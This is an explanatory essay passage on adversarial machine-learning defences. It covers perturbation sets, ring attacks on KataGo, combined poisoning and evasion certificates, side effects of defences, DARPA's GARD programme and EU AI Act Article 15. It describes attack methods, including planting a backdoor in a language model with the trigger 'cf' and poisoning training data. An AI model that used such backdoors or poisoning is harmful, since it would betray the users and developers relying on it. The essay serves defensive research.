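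NIST concludes from Vassilev's theorem that organizations should stop treating security as something they can finish. It recommends that red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly search for new adversarial prompts, and that developers keep updating their guardrails against what the teams find. It also advises organizations to limit the damage from successful attacks and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

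This is good advice even though the theorem doesn't support it. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences, which is a good enough reason to keep looking for failures and plan for them. Biggio and Roli recommended a similar cycle in 2017 without appealing to Gödel. But monitoring shouldn't replace a guarantee where one is available. If software can stop an agent from making payments, the defender doesn't need to rely on finding every prompt that might cause one.

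The economic aim is also difficult to check. AI agents are making attacks cheaper, so a defence that costs too much to break this year may not next year. Unannounced updates also prevent researchers from comparing results over time, as Rando and colleagues point out. A company that follows NIST's advice could keep a fixed copy of each version for outsiders to attack. Without these copies, outsiders can't tell whether the updates are making attacks more expensive.

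## Can the attacker's options be written down in advance?

A defender who wants more than constant monitoring has to start from a perturbation set, meaning the set of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make. The value of worst-case training and certificates depends on how well that set matches what real attackers do. For images, researchers nearly always allow small changes to the pixels, and critics say that almost no real attacker works that way. This dispute doesn't arise in the board game Go, where the rules define every legal move, but Go programs far stronger than nearly all human players still lose to simple tricks.

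### Who needs an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the rules for attackers assumed in more than fifty papers on defences. In nearly all of them, the attacker receives a random input from ordinary data and may change it by at most $\varepsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real attackers and asked what limits them.

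| What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to see the change | No convincing case found |
| The content has to survive | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright detector |
| The input must not look suspicious | Passing a face recognition camera and its guards in disguise |
| The input has to do its job | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

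People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to limit changes to 8 units per pixel. The usual example in papers on defences is a stop sign with subtle changes that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker can instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

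An attacker who can choose which input to submit may not need to change it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs make this easier. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who submits random images needs about 16 tries on average against the leading robust model and 200 against the best ordinary one.

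Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which withstands changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They drew a straight line across each image at a random angle, which leaves the digit easy to read, and needed a median of six tries to cause a mistake. When they changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

### Small changes as a minimum test

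Ian Goodfellow, a member of the team, wrote a dissent from part of this argument in the paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether they also work on other models. The fast gradient sign method produces an error from most starting images on an undefended model, so an attacker can use it reliably, whereas the test set attack depends on luck.

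Supporters of the usual rules can also say that small changes are a minimum test. A pirate who may crop and recolour a video may also shift each pixel by 8 units. If the small set lies inside the real one, then

$$S_{\text{small}}(x) \subseteq S_{\text{real}}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust accuracy on } S_{\text{real}} \le \text{robust accuracy on } S_{\text{small}},$$

and a model that fails the small test can't pass the real one.

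This reply is correct when the attacker can make any small change to the input. That is true of the pirate, who controls every pixel, but not of someone standing in front of a camera. A malware author who makes arbitrary small changes to a file will often break the program. *Attacks that matter* (Carlini, 2021) lists "Lp perturbations don't matter" among the ways that attacking malware detectors is different. Lp refers to the standard ways of measuring the size of a change.

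Even a valid minimum test can be a poor training target. Goodfellow and two co-authors introduced small changes as a toy problem that was easy to measure, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, the best solutions came from training on the measure itself, and they didn't seem to carry over. Failing the minimum test is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but a higher score on it is a much weaker reason to give up ordinary accuracy.

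### Printed patches and other objects

Physical attacks show how far outside the usual set an attacker can go. A defender can write down a set for printed patches too:

$$S(x) = \{x' : x'_i = x_i \text{ everywhere outside some square of } k \times k \text{ pixels}\}.$$

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a square of 50 by 50 covers about 5% of the picture. But it contains 7,500 colour values, and changing each from 0 to 1 gives an overall change of $\sqrt{7500}$, or about 87, which is far larger than the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing certificate worked out earlier.

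The new set covers square patches, but not patterned glasses, a printed shirt or the bag over the stop sign. Defenders can add each of these once they think of it. They also have to decide what to leave out, since a large enough patch hides the object and no model could then give the right answer.

Physical attackers also face difficulties. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss a printed patch that stops face recognition when someone wears it on a hat. The patch worked much less well on models other than the one its designers had attacked. A guard would also notice the strange sticker, and an operator could crop it out. Raff and colleagues conclude that a defender should consider how the whole system would react before adopting a robust model.

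Some failures happen without an attacker. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* mentions a British traffic camera that read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, after which officials fined an unrelated person. Anyone who reads about that accident can now try to cause it on purpose. Defining attacks by a limit on pixel changes would not have led anyone to think of this one.

### What real attackers do

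In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system looks for phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the phishers had used tricks that security experts have known about for decades.

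That sample could easily miss a sophisticated attack. The detector should classify a page built with gradients as harmless with high confidence, so the page wouldn't appear among the uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

Their other evidence suggests why attackers might not bother. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems are also harder to query than the ones in most papers. Facebook's spam detection has several layers. The outer ones block attempts to send many queries, and the result doesn't come back at once, so a spammer may never learn which change worked.

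More recent reports fit the same pattern. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds little. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) is a better example. It reports that researchers at Barracuda, an email security company, identified more than a million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text that got them past filters, including AI-based ones. Graham-Cumming demonstrated this trick of adding words in 2004, but attackers now use language models to do it on a large scale.

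The hidden text slightly complicates Gilmer and colleagues' argument, because these attackers do want a change that the reader can't see. But they can add whole paragraphs, so a set that allows only small changes to the message would still leave out the attack.

The lack of reported gradient attacks is weak evidence that they are rare. Grosse et al. could assemble only 32 AI security incidents for *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, and the published reports left out crucial information about the companies and their systems. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models, and the others may not recognize a gradient attack when one happens.

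An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, a search otherwise much like one that uses gradients. AI agents can already devise attacks on some published defences for a few dollars each, so attackers' past habits may be a poor guide to what they do next.

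Robustness to small changes is probably the wrong priority for most companies today. Raff and colleagues agree, but they make an exception for products that attackers can take home and study. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus program with a list of files it trusted. Researchers extracted text from that list and added it to malicious files, which the program then judged harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies in such cases. But the attacker's options here are "any file with extra text added", a set that isn't defined by the size of the change.

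### Go, where the rules list every move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. On each turn, an attacker can only play on an empty point or pass, subject to a few restrictions. Ordinary and robust performance also don't conflict, because a perfect strategy would be good against every opponent.

KataGo is the strongest freely available Go program. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches ahead from them, with more "visits" per move meaning more search. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, but only with a two-stone head start, according to the Korean news report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

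In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, used that copy to predict replies to its moves, and learned only from its own side of the games. The attackers could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its parameters.

The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attack lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it learned a much more serious attack. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game,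 and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

The ring attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond human strength. At ten million visits, where a single move can take over an hour, the attack still won 36 of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet the program plays so badly in general that amateurs beat it.

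People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records, won more than 90% of games against a leading KataGo bot online, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Ke Jie, a former opponent of AlphaGo, described the trick in August, saying that people can beat top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. His remark doesn't establish how often this works against the newest versions.

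### Three defences for KataGo

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developers had already begun, was to start a small share of training games from positions where a ring attack is under way. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutions process the board.

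Both kinds of extra training worked well against attacks the program had trained on. The table shows how newly trained attackers performed. The 27% figure comes from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
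| Extra positions, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from both attacks that beat the December version, but it still lost to an attack that used a larger ring. The attacker from the ninth round used 26% as much computation as its opponent, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. The transformer result rules out convolutions as the sole cause of the weakness, although that program was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players. *ResTNet* (2024) combines convolutions with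 transformers and brought the original ring attack's success rate well below 70.44%, but a known attack is easier to resist than a new one.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker in the table almost always lost once its opponent searched 4,096 positions per move, and further training didn't help it. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. These results could reasonably satisfy a defender who faces only attacks that use little computation, but not one who needs a guarantee.

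### Why the complete list didn't help

KataGo's developer explains the failures in a discussion of *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*. Rings differ in size, in whether they contain safe space, in whether the stones inside are alive, and in many other ways. The developer lists about ten such differences. If each had only three possibilities, there would be $3^{10}$, or 59,049, kinds of ring, each of which can occur in countless positions. An attacker needs only one kind that KataGo misjudges. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough.

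The gift attack exploits the rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position, which KataGo's network receives as an input. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the repetition rule is changed. The rule matters so rarely that the network apparently never learned when it applies.

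In principle, someone could find a perfect strategy for Go by working backwards from every possible final position. But Go has about $10^{172}$ positions, and a computer that had examined $10^{20}$ of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in $10^{134}$. Training and testing can therefore only sample the positions, and the defender's sample did not include the ones the attacker found.

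The number of options is only part of the explanation. An attacker who can change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 units has as many as $17^{3072}$ options, or about $10^{3780}$, far more than the number of Go positions. Certificates still cover all of them for some images, because they use bounds on each neuron's output that apply to every allowed input at once. Nobody has a comparable bound for KataGo's play over a whole game. A defender therefore needs both a correct list of the attacker's options and a way to reason about all of them without trying each one.

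Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But many of the usual explanations for poor robustness don't apply to Go, because the program is extremely strong, the rules are exact, and human players can easily learn to avoid the ring attack. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages has none of these advantages.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

The dispute over perturbation sets is partly about money, so losses in actual use could help to settle it. Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model and a robust one. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $c_a$ the cost of an error under attack, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error, and $z$ the ordinary accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model and the robust one withstands a share $R$ of them. Leaving aside the cost of training,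 the robust model is worth using if

$$p\,c_a\,R \;>\; (1-p)\,c_n\,z.$$

(Raff and colleagues assume that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. Using $R$ drops that assumption.)

For the leading CIFAR-10 models, $z$ is 5.8 percentage points and $R$ is at most 73.7% against changes of 8 units. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, attacks must make up at least 7.3% of inputs before the robust model is the better choice. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar threshold, 7.1%, for another defence. If an error under attack is a hundred times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and the share of attacks among a bank's inputs might well be higher than that.

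The important quantity is $R$, which must be the share of *real* attacks that the model withstands. If attackers knock over signs, $R$ is zero and the robust model never pays for itself, whatever its score on RobustBench. A company could measure the effect by randomly assigning accounts to an ordinary or a robust model and comparing losses over several months, long enough for attackers to adapt. It would also have to watch total losses, because attackers may move to the unprotected accounts. Random audits, which Raff and colleagues recommend anyway, would help estimate $p$. If experts who can recognize an attack check 3,000 random decisions and find none, the company can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.1%.

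A trial in actual use would be more informative than Brückner and Scheffer's test on later spam, because the attackers would be responding to the defence. Critics of stated sets of attacker options should change their minds if the robust model keeps losses down after attackers have had time to respond. If the model does well in the laboratory but losses stay the same, supporters should accept that they chose the wrong set. For Go, a fair test would be whether a program withstands new attackers trained with as much computation as it used.

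## Do guarantees against separate attacks add up?

Even a correct list of what an attacker can do to an input covers only one stage of an attack. The same attacker might also post pages that end up in the training data, or query the finished model to find out whose records it was trained on. Most guarantees cover one of these attacks and assume that the others don't happen. A defender with one certificate for altered inputs and another against poisoning can still be beaten by an attacker who does both, because the first certificate holds only for a fixed trained model and the second only for a fixed input.

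### Two valid proofs and a successful attack

A malware detector might compute a single number for each file and assign the file to the class with the nearer training average. If its training set contains ten harmless files with an average of 0 and ten malicious files with an average of 10, the boundary is at 5. The detector then correctly classifies a malicious file with the number 6, and has a certificate for that answer against any change to the file's number smaller than 1.

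Suppose an attacker adds two files to the training set, each with the number 36 and the label "harmless". The harmless average rises to $72/12 = 6$ and the boundary moves to 8. The detector now classifies the malicious file as harmless. The proof behind its certificate is still valid, and the certificate covers any change smaller than 2, which is twice the radius certified for the correct answer before the attack.

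A defender might respond by also proving that poisoning doesn't change the answer. Suppose the attacker can insert only one training file, labeled "harmless" and with a number of at most 11, and can change a submitted file's number by at most 0.9. Inserting the training file can raise the boundary from 5 to 5.5, which is still below the submitted file's number, 6. Changing the submitted file can lower its number from 6 to 5.1, which is still above the original boundary. The defender can therefore prove that each attack fails on its own. But an attacker who does both submits a file at 5.1 to a detector with its boundary at 5.5, and the detector classifies the file as harmless.

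The two attacks succeed together because they use up the same margin. A joint certificate has to cover every combination. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training sets that the attacker could have produced and $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, it must show that

$$f_{\mathcal{A}(D')}(x') = y \quad \text{for every } D' \in \mathcal{D} \text{ and every } x' \in S(x).$$

In the example, this holds if the attacker can change the submitted file by less than 0.5.

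Poisoning also weakens certificates on real networks. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that adds correctly labelled images to the training data and reduces the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30%. The poisoned images also worked against other smoothing defences and network designs. The attack doesn't produce certified wrong answers, but smaller certificates can still do harm. If a company sends every uncertified input to a human reviewer, an attacker can overwhelm the reviewers, a danger described in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021).

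### Several kinds of altered input

Defenses against two separate attacks may not combine into a defense against both, even when the attacker only alters inputs. Tramèr and Boneh proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) for the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. One attacker can shift every feature slightly, which is enough to disguise the weak features but not to reverse the strong one. Another can change the features by 2 in total, which is enough to reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the weak ones.

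Suppose a classifier receives an input whose strong feature points to "yes" and whose weak features point to "no". It may be a "yes" input with shifted weak features or a "no" input with a reversed strong feature. The two look identical, so the classifier must get one wrong. Its average accuracy over the two attacks can't exceed 50%, which it could also achieve by always answering "yes".

Photographs are less extreme. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against small shifts of up to 4 units per pixel value, against concentrated changes of up to 2,000 units in total, and against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with sideways shifts of up to 3 pixels. They then let the attacker choose the more harmful of two kinds of change for each image:

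| Network | Small shifts or concentrated changes | Small shifts or rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on small shifts only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Trained on the other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained on both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if robustness added up | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| Trained on both kinds, attacker mixes them | 58.0% | 56.0% |

Training on both kinds lowers accuracy by about five points compared with the ideal, which many defenders could accept. Mixing is a bigger problem for the second pair. An attacker who combines part of the permitted rotation with part of the permitted shift lowers accuracy by almost ten more points, even though the network trained on larger rotations and larger shifts.

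The result was worse for handwritten digits. Separate networks could each withstand one of three kinds of change, but a single network trained on all three kept only about half of its accuracy. Training had made its gradients useless to two of the attacks, so it looked robust until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients. The 2018 tests had found no such problem with adversarial training, but that result was for one kind of change.

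A defender must also prepare for kinds of attack that nobody has listed. In *Position Paper*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) put these problems into one framework by comparing the attacks known to each side. In simultaneous robustness, the defender knows every kind of attack in advance. In unforeseen robustness, the attacker uses a kind the defender doesn't know about. In continual adaptive robustness, both sides learn new kinds of attack after deployment, and the defender must update the model without losing its earlier robustness.

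Current defences do worst against unforeseen attacks. Dai and colleagues cite a network that kept 66.65% accuracy against the kind of change it had trained on and 0.76% against small spatial distortions of the image. In a later version of the paper, they report that the best defence on a benchmark of many attacks kept 3.30% accuracy under the most harmful one. They think it unlikely that a single model will ever withstand all current and future kinds of attack, and propose that researchers also aim for quick recovery. They define a resilient defence as one that stays robust to known attacks, keeps some robustness to a new one, returns to the earlier standard of robustness within a set time, and remains accurate on ordinary inputs throughout.

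The time limit changes which defence is best. If retraining takes a week, attackers have a week to exploit the new method, so a faster but slightly less robust update may prevent more harm. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) presents the first defence designed for this setting. Adapting within a time limit is a useful goal, and easier to check than NIST's general advice to keep updating. But it assumes that the defender notices the new attack, and after KataGo's developers updated their program against known attacks, new ones still succeeded.

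### Defences that create other weaknesses

A defence against one attack can make another easier. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested six robust training methods, three of which relied on proven bounds, and found that all six made membership inference easier.

Their attack alters an image within the usual limit and checks how confident the model remains in the correct answer. It works because robust training protects the training images far better than new ones. On CIFAR-10, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and 47% on test images. An image that withstands the attack is therefore more likely to come from the training set. When half of the images were from the training set, the attacker guessed correctly for 75.7% of them, compared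 with 57.4% for an ordinary network. Song and colleagues measure the advantage over random guessing as

$$2 \times (\text{share of correct guesses} - 0.5),$$

which rose from 14.9% to 51.3%. On a small collection of face photographs, the advantage rose by a factor of up to 4.5.

The leak comes largely from overfitting, so more training data should reduce it. Today's best robust CIFAR-10 model was trained on far more images and may leak much less, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment on it.

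In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) collected the side effects of seven defences on eight risks. Adversarial training makes it easier to reconstruct training data, and often makes accuracy less equal across classes. Private training protects records but can make a model easier to fool with altered inputs. Removing outliers to get rid of poisoned data makes the model memorise other records more strongly, so those records become easier to identify. Some defences need a weakness to work. For example, one way to prove that a model was stolen is to show that it makes the same mistakes as the original on certain adversarial examples, which fails if the model is robust to them.

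Duddu and colleagues found no research on 14 of the 56 combinations, so they looked for a way to predict the missing results. They suspect that most side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. They list factors that influence both, such as the model's size and how differently it behaves on training data and new data. If a defence increases a factor and that factor increases a risk, the defence should increase the risk too.

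This rule explains known results better than it predicts new ones. In Duddu and colleagues' table, adversarial training and membership inference share six factors. Four suggest that adversarial training should reduce leakage, and only two suggest the increase that Song and colleagues measured. When factors conflict, Duddu and colleagues rely on expert judgement to decide which one dominates, which is much easier after seeing the result. Their review is useful as a list of combinations that still need testing.

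Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, provide software for such tests and used it on two of the 14 untested combinations. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on an attacker's ability to infer a person's race or sex, and removing outliers hardly affected how closely a stolen copy matched the original model. They also tested whether private training stops backdoors in a language model with three billion parameters. The model learned to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker inserted the letters "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave them the label it wanted. The table shows how often the backdoor then worked:

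| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Private, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training looks like an excellent defence against backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned sentences, but useless in a test with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues attribute this to differential privacy weakening as the number of poisoned records grows. That fits the trend, but the proof doesn't explain the protection they measured. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the formal guarantee allows 67 records to multiply the probability of the attacker's result by up to $e^{67}$, or about $10^{29}$, and it becomes vacuous with far fewer records than that. The low success rates come from tests of one simple backdoor, and an attacker who knew about the private training might do better. Private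 training also reduced ordinary accuracy. With 67 poisoned sentences, accuracy was 90.1% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 94.2% at $\varepsilon = 8$, compared with 95.8% for a model with clean data and no defence.

### Certificates for poisoning and evasion together

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) computes a joint certificate by passing intervals through the whole training process. Each training image becomes a range of possible images. The first training step then produces a range of possible gradients, which produces a range of possible parameters, and this repeats until training ends. Finally, FullCert passes a range of possible test inputs through all the possible models at once. If every result is correct, no combination of the two attacks can succeed.

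The ranges grow very quickly. Suppose a parameter lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the next update subtracts something between 0.4 and 0.6. The new value lies between 1.3 and 1.7, a range twice as wide. Subtracting one interval from another always adds their widths, so the range grows with every update.

Lorenz and colleagues therefore get only very small guarantees. They trained a network to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, allowing for changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel in both training and test images. The network was certified and correct on 60% of test images, while guessing would get about half right. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is about 39 times the certified limit. The work shows that a joint proof is possible, but it doesn't yet protect against a real attack.

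Other joint certificates cover different changes. BagFlip, which Yuhao Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, trains 1,000 models on random samples of the data. Its guarantee covers a small number of altered pixels or labels and holds with high probability. When Lorenz and colleagues compared the two methods, each worked only for the kind of change it was designed for. The 2026 certificate that combines private training with noise on the input also covers both stages.

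Partition voting is a simpler way to combine two existing guarantees. Suppose a defender trains 250 models on separate parts of the data, and 180 of them are certified to give the same answer for every input within a radius $r$ of the original. Each record an attacker inserts or deletes can affect only one model. After 54 such changes, at least 126 of the certified models are unaffected and still give that answer for every input within $r$. Since 126 is a majority of 250, the result of the vote stays the same even if the attacker both poisons the training data and perturbs the input.

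The proof is short because the poisoning guarantee is based on the number of corrupted models and the evasion guarantee applies to each model separately. In practice, it is hard to train models that are good enough to certify. Levine and Feizi's 250 models for CIFAR-10 individually misclassified most ordinary images, and training them for certificates would make them even less accurate.

### The GARD programme

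DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made the best-known attempt to defend against broad classes of attack. It announced the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 because existing defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes models robust, defences that would work against many kinds of attack in a given situation, and realistic ways to test them. It compared the goal to an immune system, which recognizes and remembers threats.

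GARD's most widely used products are testing tools. Two Six Technologies built Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions. IBM expanded its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published more than a thousand photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. Researchers at Google contributed teaching material on how to test a defence properly. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024.

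The programme didn't produce a defence that works against attacks in general, and its tools don't solve the problem of side effects either. Waheed and colleagues judged the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox the most comprehensive of the eleven security libraries they surveyed, but found that none of them could measure how a defence against one attack affects unrelated risks.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

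Article 15 of the EU's AI Act already covers these attacks together. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in products, and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

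The article doesn't specify a perturbation set, a number of poisoned records or a tolerated failure rate, so a provider can comply without proving anything. But it does make it hard to justify considering only one kind of attack. A company that uses adversarial training against altered inputs, and ignores the additional leakage of training records this causes, addresses one item on the list while making another worse.

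In 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The others, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development. The standards bodies will have to decide how a provider should test for several attacks at once, which the article does not specify.

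### One framework or several guarantees

One response is that researchers need a single framework for every kind of attack. The malware detector supports this view, because two correct proofs failed to rule out a simple combined attack. So do the side effects, which researchers miss when they measure one risk at a time. Supporters can add that attackers aren't bound by the field's division into evasion, poisoning and privacy.

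No current framework covers all the main attacks in a useful way. The Bayesian framework of Arce and colleagues unifies several defences against altered inputs, but doesn't cover poisoned training data or leaked records. NIST's taxonomy includes them all, but it only defines terms and can't be used to prove a guarantee. A joint guarantee for poisoning and evasion can be stated in one line of mathematics, but it is hard to prove for a useful network, and a broader definition would make the proof harder.

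The other response is that separate guarantees are enough if engineers join them carefully. Engineers do this with other complex systems, and some guarantees in machine learning already allow it. Differential privacy has a rule for adding up the leakage from several models. CaMeL's guarantee about an agent's tool calls holds whatever the quarantined model returns, so it still holds if an attacker has poisoned that model. It doesn't hold if the attacker has poisoned the privileged model, which writes the program, so defenders know to protect that model from poisoned data.

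In each case, the guarantees add up only if one supplies what the next one assumes. An ordinary poisoning certificate shows that the answer to one input would stay the same, but not how much of the margin remains, which an evasion certificate needs to know. Partition voting supplies what is needed because it limits how many models the attacker can corrupt. The second response is therefore the better guide for defenders today, provided that "joining" means checking assumptions and not just installing several defences. Defenders still need to measure side effects such as leakage directly on the finished system, with every defence switched on and attackers free to combine their methods.
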